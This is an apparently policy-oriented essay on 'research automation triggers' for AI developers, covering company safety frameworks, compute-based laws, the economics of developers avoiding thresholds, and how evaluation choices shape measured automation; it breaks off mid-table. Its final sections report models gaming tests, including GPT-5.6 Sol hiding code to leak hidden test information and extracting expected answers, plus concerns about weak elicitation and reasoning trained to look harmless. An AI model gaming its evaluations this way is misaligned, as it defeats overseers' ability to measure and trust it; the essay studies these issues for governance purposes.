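# How AI developers could avoid research automation triggers, and which metrics resist it

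## What a research automation trigger is

A research automation trigger is a rule that places obligations on an AI developer once AI systems do a set share of its research or speed it up by a set amount. Research automation means using AI systems to develop AI systems, from choosing ideas to analysing results. The obligations could include outside testing, a waiting period before the next model, or a shift of computing power to other work.

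*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which followed a July 2025 workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two worries behind the idea of a research automation trigger. The first is that people will understand and control less of the research as AI systems do more of it. The second is that faster research will leave companies, governments and the public less time to react to each new capability. The workshop participants disagreed widely about how likely the extreme scenarios are but broadly agreed that preparation should start now.

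As of early December 2026, no statute in force appears to contain a research automation trigger. AI companies have written voluntary thresholds for research automation (a threshold is the level at which a trigger takes effect), several governments have laws that use computing power and revenue as triggers, and companies and think tanks have made proposals. The developer that a trigger would burden usually also keeps the records that would show whether it has crossed the threshold.

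### The stages of AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages. First, researchers come up with ideas and decide which ones deserve time and computing power. Second, they design experiments, which in practice involves a lot of writing and debugging code, and collecting or generating data. Third, they run the experiments. This can be as simple as starting a program, but a large training run needs people to spread the work over many machines, watch for signs of failure and step in. Fourth, they analyse the results, which suggests new ideas.

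Toner and colleagues divide the same work by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, interpret surprises and allocate computing power, while research engineers write code, fix bugs and keep experiments running. AI systems have advanced furthest in engineering. Chan and colleagues note that Alphabet reports AI generates half of Google's new code, and one employee of a leading company told the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to produce around a thousand practice environments for training future models. There is less evidence on how well AI systems choose ideas. In one early experiment, they predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts.

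Full automation is easy to define. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, uses the term for a research process that AI systems run from end to end. Partial automation covers everything short of that, from a researcher who asks a model for hypotheses to teams of AI agents that finish whole projects under supervision. Toner and colleagues chose not to separate cases where AI systems help a researcher from cases where they replace one, because real workflows mix the two. That is reasonable in a workshop report but awkward in a rule, because a trigger set at "half of research" has to specify how to count an experiment that a person conceived, a model coded and both debugged.

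There is also no settled definition of AI research, the total against which the automated share is measured. Toner and colleagues define it as work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, including the design and manufacture of better hardware. Chan and colleagues include safety and security research. The same laboratory would have a different automated share under each definition.

The share of research that AI systems do is also only loosely connected to the speed of research, so a laboratory could meet a trigger based on one and not the other in the same month. If AI systems do a fraction *s* of a project instantly, and people do the rest at the old pace, one step after another, the project runs 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. That is twice as fast when *s* is one half and ten times as fast when it is nine tenths. Real gains should be smaller, since experiments still wait for computing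 power. The measurements so far fit this loose connection. Fist and colleagues report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found a new and steeper trend in capability with its recent Mythos models in its own benchmarking, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

### The six parts of a trigger

Suppose a rule says that once AI systems do half of a developer's research work, the developer must pass an outside test before it trains its next model. Applying this rule requires knowing six things.

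1. The quantity measured. Here it is a share of research work. It could also be a speed-up, a test score, or one of the indicators that Chan and colleagues propose, such as how researchers spend their time or how much of the research budget goes to capital instead of labour.
2. The unit counted. A rule may cover a single model, a research team or a company. It may also add in the company's affiliates, meaning the firms that control it, that it controls, or that share control with it.
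3. The level. Half, in this case. A drafter who prefers "twice as fast as before" must also define "before".
4. Who measures. The developer, an auditor whom the developer pays, or a government agency.
5. The date. A yearly count, a test before public release and a test before internal use can give different answers, because, as Toner and colleagues point out, companies often put new models to work on their own research before releasing them.
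6. What follows. Publishing a report is cheap. Stopping a training run is expensive, and the incentive to stay under the threshold grows with the expense.

A developer that wants to avoid the rule can work on any of the six.

### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a voluntary safety framework that covers research automation. All three combine a test of substitution (whether AI systems could do the researchers' work) with a test of speed (whether AI progress is faster than it used to be). The table paraphrases Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

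| Framework | Substitution | Speed | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five | Overall AI capability advances at double the baseline rate, plausibly because of research automation | Outside review of any heavily redacted risk report; delay in some cases where Anthropic leads |
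| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | "High": help worth a strong mid-career research engineer for every researcher. "Critical": an agent better than human research scientists | "Critical": a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for months | "High": stronger security. "Critical": no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, version 3, September 2025 | A model could do all the work of any Google team that works on improving AI, at comparable cost | AI progress runs substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security for the model; a safety review before large-scale internal use |

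None of these companies defines its threshold as a percentage of research work. The substitution tests mostly concern what models could do, regardless of what work staff actually give them, and the speed tests measure results.

Anthropic's speed test is the most fully specified. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency of algorithms, the year's "effective scale-up" is 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a scale-up of 9 × 9 = 81. Earlier wording could be read as setting the threshold at doubled researcher productivity, but Anthropic (2026) ruled that reading out in April. The difference is large, because doubling research labour need not double its output. Progress must run at twice the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations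 without much help from AI. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. That finding alone would not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because it compares development speed with the previous year's, while the test compares capability gains with the pre-automation record.

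Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer have the final word on each risk report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. In February 2026, under an earlier version of the threshold, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

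Anthropic lists demanding safeguards for any company that crosses the threshold, but says it cannot commit to following them while competitors do not. It does promise an outside review when a risk report covers a model past the threshold and leaves out important information. It also promises to delay development, if necessary, when it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The same policy has a smaller trigger based on use, which requires Anthropic's periodic risk reports to cover any internal model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

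OpenAI's wording may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was redrafting the Preparedness Framework. In November, OpenAI published safeguards for three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), including training without an internet connection, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). It is unclear whether the 2025 thresholds remain in force alongside these safeguards.

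### The triggers now in law

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. However, the triggers in those laws are based on something much simpler than research automation.

California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, covers a model once its training, including later fine-tuning, has used more than 10^26 computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on developers of such models that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Each of these developers must publish and follow a safety framework. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

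The EU AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and gives it a different legal role. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, which means its developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

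Operations and revenue are useful measures because engineers and accountants can add them up, but they don't show who does the research. These laws treat a developer with two thousand researchers the same as one with fifty people supervising AI agents if their training runs and revenues match. Toner and colleagues noted in January 2026 that the first transparency mandates do not focus on indicators of research automation.

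SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so a research automation threshold written into one of those frameworks could indirectly gain some legal force. But Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and handles SB 53's requirements in separate documents, so California may not be able to enforce the definition in the table above.

### Proposals for new triggers

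Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) reported at the end of November that AI legislation in the United States had largely stalled, and that this might change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive made the proposal closest to a research automation trigger. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) asks for a law with "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build more advanced ones. The rule would depend on how capable a model is, so no one would need to calculate what share of the research AI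 systems do. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

OpenAI prefers a capability measure. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, also from November, proposes a series of thresholds based mainly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and would have developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their scores with one another, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), and outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban superintelligent AI outright. It also targets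 what a system can do, regardless of how much AI contributed to making it.

### What crossing might cost

The least burdensome consequence of a trigger is disclosure. In September OpenAI asked for shared international measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports. It also called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, according to Arab48's *أوبن إيه آي" تحذر من مخاطر التطوير الذاتي للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Together the two requests come close to compulsory tracking of research automation, though OpenAI did not explicitly call for it. It described the international standards as technical groundwork, with no licensing and no approval before release, and left each government to decide whether to write them into law.

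Safeguards and delays are a bigger burden, and a few figures exist, all from voluntary decisions. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of computing power. Anthropic has postponed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). OpenAI says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

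The Institute for Progress proposal would affect more of a company's plans. Fist and colleagues wrote it in response to a July 2026 letter in which over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI development. They find "pace" vague and define it conditionally. Analysts would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a developer exceeded a threshold, policy would give it an incentive to move computing power and staff from those activities to either diffusion, which means running existing models for users and building applications, or research that makes further automation safer by improving the models or making society more resilient to them.

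Developers can keep making progress under this plan, and the authors expect that AI capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. Developers would lose the research they could otherwise have done with the same chips and people, just when automation has made that research most productive. How much they lose depends on where officials draw the line between risky and safe research. A better tool for monitoring AI agents presumably counts as safety work and a more efficient training method does not, but a technique that makes agents more reliable at long tasks could be classified either way.

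## Why a costly threshold invites avoidance

A developer close to a threshold can estimate the cost of crossing it and compare that with the cost of staying below. It can cross and meet the obligations, or hold back by giving AI systems less of its research than it otherwise would. It can also misreport its level of automation, or restructure, for example by moving its most automated work into a company that the rule does not count. If money is all that matters, the developer will choose the cheapest option.

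Restructuring of this kind is avoidance because it follows the letter of the rule but defeats its purpose, while misreporting is evasion because it breaks the rule. Holding back is harder to classify because the answer depends on the rule's purpose. If lawmakers want people to keep doing half of the research, a developer that stays at 49 percent has done what they asked. But if they want outsiders to test highly automated laboratories, a developer that gets down to 49 percent by having staff do a few tasks its AI systems could handle has escaped the test while barely changing its research.

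Developers are tempted to stay below a trigger because it usually creates a notch, a point at which the burden of a rule jumps instead of rising gradually. With a threshold of 50 percent, a developer at 49.9 percent avoids every obligation that applies at 50 percent. If obligations rose gradually, it would gain little by lowering its figure by a point. Economists look for responses to a notch by counting the firms on either side of it, and they call an unusual cluster just below the threshold bunching.

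### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A law sets its threshold at 50 percent of research work, and compliance costs $200 million a year. A developer's true level is *g* percentage points above 50. Holding back by *g* points costs $2 million × *g*². Each further point costs more than the one before because a sensible manager first hands back to people the tasks on which AI saves the least. Misreporting by *g* points costs $0.5 million × *g*², because a small understatement needs only some altered records but a large one needs many people to cooperate.

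| True level | Comply | Hold back | Misreport, no penalty | Misreport, expected penalty of $150m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | $200m | $50m | $12.5m | $162.5m |
| 60% | $200m | $200m | $50m | $200m |
| 65% | $200m | $450m | $112.5m | $262.5m |
| 70% | $200m | $800m | $200m | $350m |
| 75% | $200m | $1,250m | $312.5m | $462.5m |

With no penalty, misreporting always costs a quarter as much as holding back, so no developer holds back. Misreporting also costs less than compliance until the gap reaches 20 points, so every developer between 50 and 70 percent misreports and every developer above 70 percent complies.

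With an expected penalty of $150 million for misreporting, such as a one-in-four chance of a $600 million fine, holding back becomes the cheapest option for gaps below 10 points and compliance the cheapest above that. At a gap of exactly 10 points, all three options cost $200 million, so $150 million is the smallest expected penalty that removes misreporting. With an expected penalty of $100 million, developers between about 58 and 64 percent would still misreport.

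A developer could also mix the two methods. The cheapest mix is to hold back by a fifth of the gap and misreport the rest, which costs $0.4 million × *g*². If developers can do this, the penalty has to reach $160 million to eliminate misreporting.

Restructuring is different because its cost does not depend on the gap. Suppose a developer can move its automated research outside the count for $600 million, or $120 million a year over five years. That annual cost is less than the $200 million cost of compliance at every level of automation, so no developer complies, even at 95 percent. With the $150 million penalty in place, developers hold back when the gap is up to about 8 points and restructure when it is larger. The penalty for misreporting does not deter restructuring, because the developer reports truthfully on a company that no longer does the automated research.

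The regulator sees only the reported figures. If many of them cluster just under 50 percent, it cannot tell from that cluster alone whether developers have changed their work or only their reports. In the version with no penalty and no restructuring, reports cluster just under 50 percent and none fall between 50 and 70, although no laboratory has changed how it works. This is a reporting response, because only the reported number has changed. With the penalty, reports again cluster just under 50 percent, next to a narrower gap, but this is a real response, because developers have cut the amount of research their AI systems do.

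### How firms have responded to notches

Because there is no binding trigger to study, the evidence has to come from other regulated industries. The best-known case is French labour law. For most of the 2000s and early 2010s, a French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council (elected staff representatives with their own budget), form a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and accept higher costs for collective dismissals.

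*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used the tax returns of all French firms from 1995 to 2007, concentrating on the roughly 200,000 in manufacturing. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as firm size increases. In the French data, the curve has a bulge just before 50 employees, a valley from 50 to about 59, and a lower level from there on. About 12 percent of firms with 49 employees still had 49 the following year, while only 4 percent of firms with 47 employees and 2 percent of firms with 52 stayed the same size.

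In Garicano and colleagues' model, as in the example above, each manager chooses between stopping at 49 employees and growing past the threshold at a cost, and the marginal manager finds the two equally profitable. From the bulge, the valley and the drop, they estimated that the rules cost the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour, or about €14,000 a year for a firm with 59 employees. If the estimate is right, a modest cost was enough to keep firms small.

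However, employers state their own number of employees on the tax return. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, recalculated that number from social security records, which list every job in every firm, and the spike at 49 disappeared. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?*, a policy brief on this research by Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), reports that the share of firms that declared fewer employees than they had rose from about 50 percent to 70 percent at the threshold. The share that left out exactly one employee jumped at a true size of 50, the share that left out two jumped at 51, and so on, a pattern that carelessness would not produce.

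The explanation resembles the version of the worked example without a penalty. The headcount on the tax form does not affect the firm's tax, so inspectors have little reason to check it, while errors in the social security declaration bring heavy fines. Legally, whether a firm must have a works council depends on a different count, based on monthly full-time equivalents. Outsiders could not calculate that count, so unions and employees had to rely on the published tax figure. Askenazy and colleagues found that the share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, jumped from about 25 to 60 percent once the declared size passed 49.

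Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting could be a major factor, citing fines and prison sentences for lying to the authorities and a ratio of about one state inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. They also found unusually high productivity and investment per worker among firms just below the threshold, as one would expect if able managers had stopped hiring and bought machines instead. But a firm with 55 employees that declares 49 will also look unusually productive per declared worker, so misreporting could explain this evidence too.

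The evidence favors misreporting as the cause of the spike. Real responses may still exist, because the estimated cost is based mostly on the lower number of firms at all sizes above 50. Garicano and colleagues also got similar estimates from social security data. Askenazy and colleagues compared firms on either side of the threshold, followed those that under-declared, and concluded that any effect on growth was probably limited.

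Japanese cars are a cleaner example of a real response. Japan sets fuel-economy targets that fall in steps as a car gets heavier. Under the rules in force until 2008, the target dropped from 13 kilometres per litre to 10.5 at 1,520 kilograms. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2014) examined every new model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between about 1,200 and 1,700 versions a year. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of versions at each weight, leaving out the weights where the target drops, and used it to predict how many versions would have been at those weights without the rule. At 1,520 kilograms there were 3.75 times as many as predicted.

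They estimated that manufacturers had made about 10 percent of vehicles heavier in response to the rule, by 110 kilograms on average. When the government moved the steps in 2009, the clusters moved to the new weights, so engineering habits or buyers' tastes are unlikely to explain them. Without falsifying anything, manufacturers responded to a rule meant to save fuel by building heavier cars, which burn more of it. They did this because the rule took weight into account and weight was cheaper to change than fuel economy.

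Firms do not always change their size to avoid a regulatory threshold. Ito and Sallee list studies in which livestock farms shrank to stay under a federal limit and some firms seem to have reduced their size to escape American securities rules. Another study found that firms moved to counties with looser air pollution rules, but found no sign that they had changed their size to qualify for an exemption. Firms have little reason to use one way of avoiding a rule when another is cheaper.

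The claim that firms will avoid AI law is still mostly conjecture. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, catalogue ways in which firms could reduce their burden under the EU AI Act while staying within its wording. They cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17 percent to development costs, while fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue. They include a tactic only if it pays, but concede that there is little documentation so far of firms using these tactics in response to the Act, and their argument relies mainly on precedents from other fields.

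### The incentive to overstate automation

At present, an AI developer may have more reason to exaggerate its research automation than to hide it. Investors pay for the prospect of faster progress, and recruits want to work where the tools are best. Companies publish automation figures voluntarily, such as Alphabet's statement about its code and OpenAI's measurements of its own research. There appears to be little direct evidence that these figures are inflated.

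Test scores are a similar case, because developers also compete on them in public. According to *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* in Issues in Science and Technology, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 disclosed that several standard benchmarks had inadvertently got into the model's training data, and others found similar contamination in Meta's Llama 2. This made it hard to tell how much of a higher score came from better ability and how much from familiarity with the questions. This is Goodhart pressure, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once people have a stake in its value, and it can happen without anyone lying.

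A trigger would give developers a reason to understate, but their existing reason to overstate would remain. In the version of the example without a penalty or restructuring, suppose that each reported percentage point is worth $10 million to a developer in easier fundraising and hiring. Overstating costs the same as understating, $0.5 million times the square of the number of points. Before the law exists, every developer overstates by 10 points, which brings in $100 million and costs $50 million.

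After the law takes effect, developers below 40 percent carry on as before. Those between 40 and 50 percent still overstate, but stop just short of the threshold. Those between 50 and 60 percent switch to understating. Those above 60 percent would lose too much prestige by reporting a figure under 50, so they comply, pay the $200 million and go on overstating by 10 points. The band that understates is half as wide as the band that misreported before the example included investors. Reports therefore cluster just under 50 percent, and a regulator who receives a figure of 49 cannot tell whether the true figure is 42 or 58.

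This assumes that investors and the regulator see the same number. If the law has its own definition of automation, the developer can give investors a generous count and the regulator a strict one, and both may be accurate. The developer then loses no prestige by understating automation in the official count, and the band widens again to 20 points. A rule that used the developer's public figure would avoid that, but the developer could stop publishing one.

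### Would leading AI developers do this?

One reason for doubt is that the companies with the most capable models are watched far more closely than a French firm with 49 employees. Journalists follow them, and many of their employees care about safety, as their July 2026 letter suggests, so a false report to a regulator might not stay secret for long. Tax research also gives this view some support. Garicano and colleagues remark that researchers are generally surprised by how little cheating they find, given the incentives. In the worked example, employees who might speak out raise the chance of exposure. If that chance rises from one in four to one in two, the expected penalty doubles to $300 million, and misreporting is not worthwhile at any level of automation.

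But employees can only expose a false number if they can work out the true one. French workers and unions could not, because the legal headcount depended on the details of every employment contract in the firm. An engineer at an AI company knows how much of her own team's work AI systems do, but she probably does not know the company-wide share, which depends on the counting method and on records she may never see. Even people who know about a deception do not always expose it. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* also recalls the Volkswagen case, in which the company's own engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran during it, even though the company had a valuable reputation to lose.

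Scrutiny also deters legal avoidance much less than illegal evasion. Yew and colleagues expect the AI Act's high fines to make firms careful to follow the letter of the law while they look for ways around its requirements, and concern for reputation should have much the same effect. A leaked memo about falsified records would cause a scandal, but one proposing to move a project to an affiliate could pass for ordinary corporate planning, and lawyers would have approved it. So scrutiny may well keep leading developers from filing false figures, but they would have reason to put more effort into legal ways of avoiding the threshold.

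The other doubt is that automation is worth too much to hold back. A developer that slows its own research while competitors do not could fall behind within months. This doubt has some merit. *Why small isn't always beautiful*, a Microeconomic Insights summary of the French research, observes that very productive firms accept the cost of the rules and grow anyway, and that Bill Gates would not have kept Microsoft tiny because of a labour law. In the worked example too, only developers within 10 points of the threshold hold back. If the loss from holding back were ten times as large, only those within about 3 points would.

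Some firms, however, do give up valuable things to stay under a threshold. The think tank ITIF (2021) reports a study of more than 150,000 French firms from 1994 to 2007, which found that rules starting at 50 employees reduced innovation, measured by patent applications, among firms just below that size. The study shares an author with the research of Garicano and colleagues, and if it also relies on declared headcounts, the dispute about misreporting applies to it too.

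A bigger problem with the argument is that the value of automation affects the cost of compliance as well as the cost of holding back. If the obligation is a waiting period, like the one Anthropic's chief executive has proposed, the developer loses that many days of automated research, and the loss grows with the value of each day. Suppose automation becomes twice as valuable, so compliance costs $400 million and holding back costs $4 million × *g*². Developers still hold back only up to a gap of 10 points. But the cost of misreporting has not changed, so without a penalty it is now worthwhile up to a gap of 28 points instead of 20, and the penalty needed to prevent it rises from $150 million to $350 million. Restructuring becomes more attractive in the same way. As automation becomes more valuable, a trigger will therefore slow research less near the threshold, and developers will spend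 more to avoid being counted.

Rapid progress makes avoidance temporary. If a developer's true automation level rises by 20 points a year, it goes from 50 to 60 percent in six months, after which complying is cheaper than holding back. If misreporting carried no penalty, the developer could use it to avoid the rule for a year. But lawmakers who want a warning before research is mostly automated would still get it six months or a year late.

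### Why statistics will not catch it

The French and Japanese researchers could detect bunching because they had data on large numbers of firms and cars, which let them estimate the distribution without the rule. A research automation trigger might cover only a handful of developers. Suppose it covers six, and that without manipulation their levels would be spread evenly between 20 and 80 percent. Each would then have a one-in-twelve chance of landing between 45 and 50 percent. Even with no manipulation, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one lands there and an 8 percent chance that two or more do. A regulator that wanted to accuse honest developers less than 5 percent of the time would have to wait until three of the six were in that band.

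Suppose avoidance triples each developer's chance of landing in the band, to one in four. Three or more developers would then be in the band only about 17 percent of the time, so the regulator would usually miss the avoidance. Among 1,200 car versions, the same tripling would put about 300 where the regulator expected 100.

The data will also be worse than these figures suggest. Ito and Sallee had too few observations at one weight step, even in a market with more than a thousand versions of cars. Japan's very small cars rarely weigh as much as 1,020 kilograms, and the uncertainty in their estimate of bunching at that step was about as large as the estimate itself. Measurement error makes bunching harder still to detect. When Garicano and colleagues simulated much larger errors in recorded firm size than they found in the French data, the bulge below 50 employees became almost impossible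 to see. Research automation will probably be harder to measure than employment. Developers may also cluster at similar levels of automation because they use similar tools at the same time, regardless of where the threshold is.

A regulator could follow one developer over time instead. A figure that climbs for two years and then stays at 49 percent for four quarters would look suspicious, but a real stall in automating research could produce the same pattern.

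Researchers uncovered the French misreporting by comparing two records of the same firm, one that the employer could adjust at no risk and one that it could not. This method doesn't depend on the spike, so it can be used on a single company, but a mismatch doesn't prove deliberate misreporting. Only 10 to 20 percent of French firms declared exactly the number of employees that Askenazy and colleagues calculated from the social security records, and around half declared too few even where they had nothing to gain. If a developer's reported automation didn't match its computing logs, an inspector would have to know how large such mismatches usually are, and with six developers there would be few to compare.

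## Shaping the measurement

A developer can report less automation without falsifying its records, because measuring research automation involves many choices: which test to run, how much effort to put into getting good performance from the model, how to score the runs, which staff to ask, and how to treat unclear answers. The developer can usually give a technical reason for whichever option it picks.

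The people measuring can get the number wrong through honest error, which they would correct if they noticed it. They can also get it wrong through motivated judgement, where each choice seems reasonable to them but they keep preferring the one that suits the company. Or they can commit fraud by reporting a number they know is false. An outsider who sees only the result usually cannot tell which of these happened.

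The best public record of such choices concerns Anthropic's decision in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold, which was then the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, later reviewed the reasoning. Anthropic was following a voluntary policy, and it had less to gain from a low reading than a firm facing a costly law would. The policy required a report on sabotage risks for models past the threshold. Anthropic announced in the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, that it would publish one even though it did not think Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold.

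### Which test counts

Anthropic built automated tests of research ability. In some, the model had to speed up machine-learning code. Others were scaled-down versions of Anthropic researchers' own projects. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on the scaled-down projects. Anthropic had set 0.6 as the score equivalent to an entry-level researcher, based on the test designer's judgement.

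Anthropic did not treat this as a crossing. It had designed the tests to rule out the ability to do a researcher's job. A model that fails them probably lacks that ability, but a model that passes may still lack something the job needs, such as the ability to manage a vague task for a week. Once Opus 4.6 had passed most of the tests, they could no longer rule the ability out, and Anthropic expected to stop using them. This reasoning is sound for these tests, but a developer facing a burdensome trigger could repeat it every time. If it retired each test that its models passed, only the tests they failed would remain.

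Anthropic also tracks how fast its models improve. In April, with Claude Mythos Preview, it introduced an index that combines hundreds of benchmarks into one capability score, and compared the recent rate of improvement with the rate in an earlier period. The result depends on which periods the company compares. It also depends on private benchmarks, so outsiders can apply the method to public scores but cannot check Anthropic's figures.

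The gains from Mythos Preview were above the earlier trend. Anthropic attributed them to causes other than AI-accelerated research and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Asking about causes is reasonable because extra staff or computing power can also speed up progress, and a trigger for research automation should not react to hiring. But the company holds almost all the evidence about causes, so a developer could explain away an inconvenient acceleration and nobody outside could contradict it. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic again judged in August that the pace of progress had not doubled, but with less confidence than before.

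The choice of test can matter more than the score. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked mainly whether the model could replace a researcher. METR objected in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it automated all of it. AI systems might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still set the direction. If setting the direction takes a tenth of a project's time, the simple formula for partial automation gives a speed-up of up to ten times. Even with that speed-up, the model would not meet a test of full replacement.

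In April, Anthropic conceded that a model might accelerate progress through narrow abilities, but thought this unlikely by default because so much talent and computing power already goes into improving models. In its view, a dramatic acceleration would take either a model that could stand in for many senior researchers or an extreme ability in some core area, which staff would notice. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic offered no measurement to support it. If METR is right about the order of events, a developer that wants to delay a trigger has an incentive to lobby for a replacement test.

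### How hard the evaluators try

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test. It includes writing better prompts, giving the model tools, and building a scaffold, which is the software that feeds the model its instructions and carries out its actions.

In one of Anthropic's tests, changing the scaffold (the software around the model) more than doubled the best result from Opus 4.6. The model had to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about one hour for a 4-fold speed-up, eight hours for 200-fold and forty hours for 300-fold. With the standard scaffold, the model's best result was 190-fold, which by that estimate is less than eight hours of expert work. With an experimental scaffold, it was 427-fold, which is more than forty hours.

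Anthropic published both figures and concluded that the model's tools might be limiting its performance more than its own ability was. A developer that wanted a low result could have stopped after the standard scaffold and truthfully reported 190. Weak elicitation takes little effort, and it is hard to detect because an experiment that nobody ran leaves no records.

Evaluators have to limit how far they go to draw out a model's best performance. In 2025 METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk and suggested that Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long software tasks with a very expensive scaffold, such as one that ran 1,000 attempts and took the consensus answer. METR did not see this as strong evidence of danger, partly because the method was impractical. A more workable standard is the performance that the developer's own researchers get from the model, because that determines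 how much of their work it does.

In that review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the group used roughly this standard. It gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including these:

- Anthropic had not trained or modified the model in a way that would silently reduce its abilities in AI research.
- METR's access was good enough to get performance comparable to the best that Anthropic had seen internally.
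- The model had no known abilities that depended on tools or settings METR had not been told about.

A list like this makes it riskier for a company to stay silent. A company that elicits its model weakly and publishes the result has said nothing false, but it would have to lie to confirm the second assumption, and employees could know that it had lied. METR asked Anthropic to let its staff read the answers, and tried to interview employees who had not seen them. By publication it had interviewed only one and found no substantial inconsistencies. METR was not able to publish the answers.

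One answer did turn out to be wrong. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Such pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that looks harmless. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The error looks honest, since correcting it weakened Anthropic's case, but it might have stayed in the report if METR had not asked.

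The ordinary conditions of a test can also change the score unintentionally. In a biology trial, experts who used Opus 4.6 to write a virology protocol scored 0.52 on average, compared with 0.61 for an earlier group who used Opus 4.5. Anthropic noted that some of the difference might be because the earlier group had four days and the later group had three. In April it found that a bug had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could otherwise take in. When it retested Opus 4.6, the score changed from 0.613 to 0.612. A developer that wanted a low score would have had no reason to look for the bug.

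### How the runs are scored

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up (METR, 2026).

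METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that graded its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated such runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
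|---|---|---|
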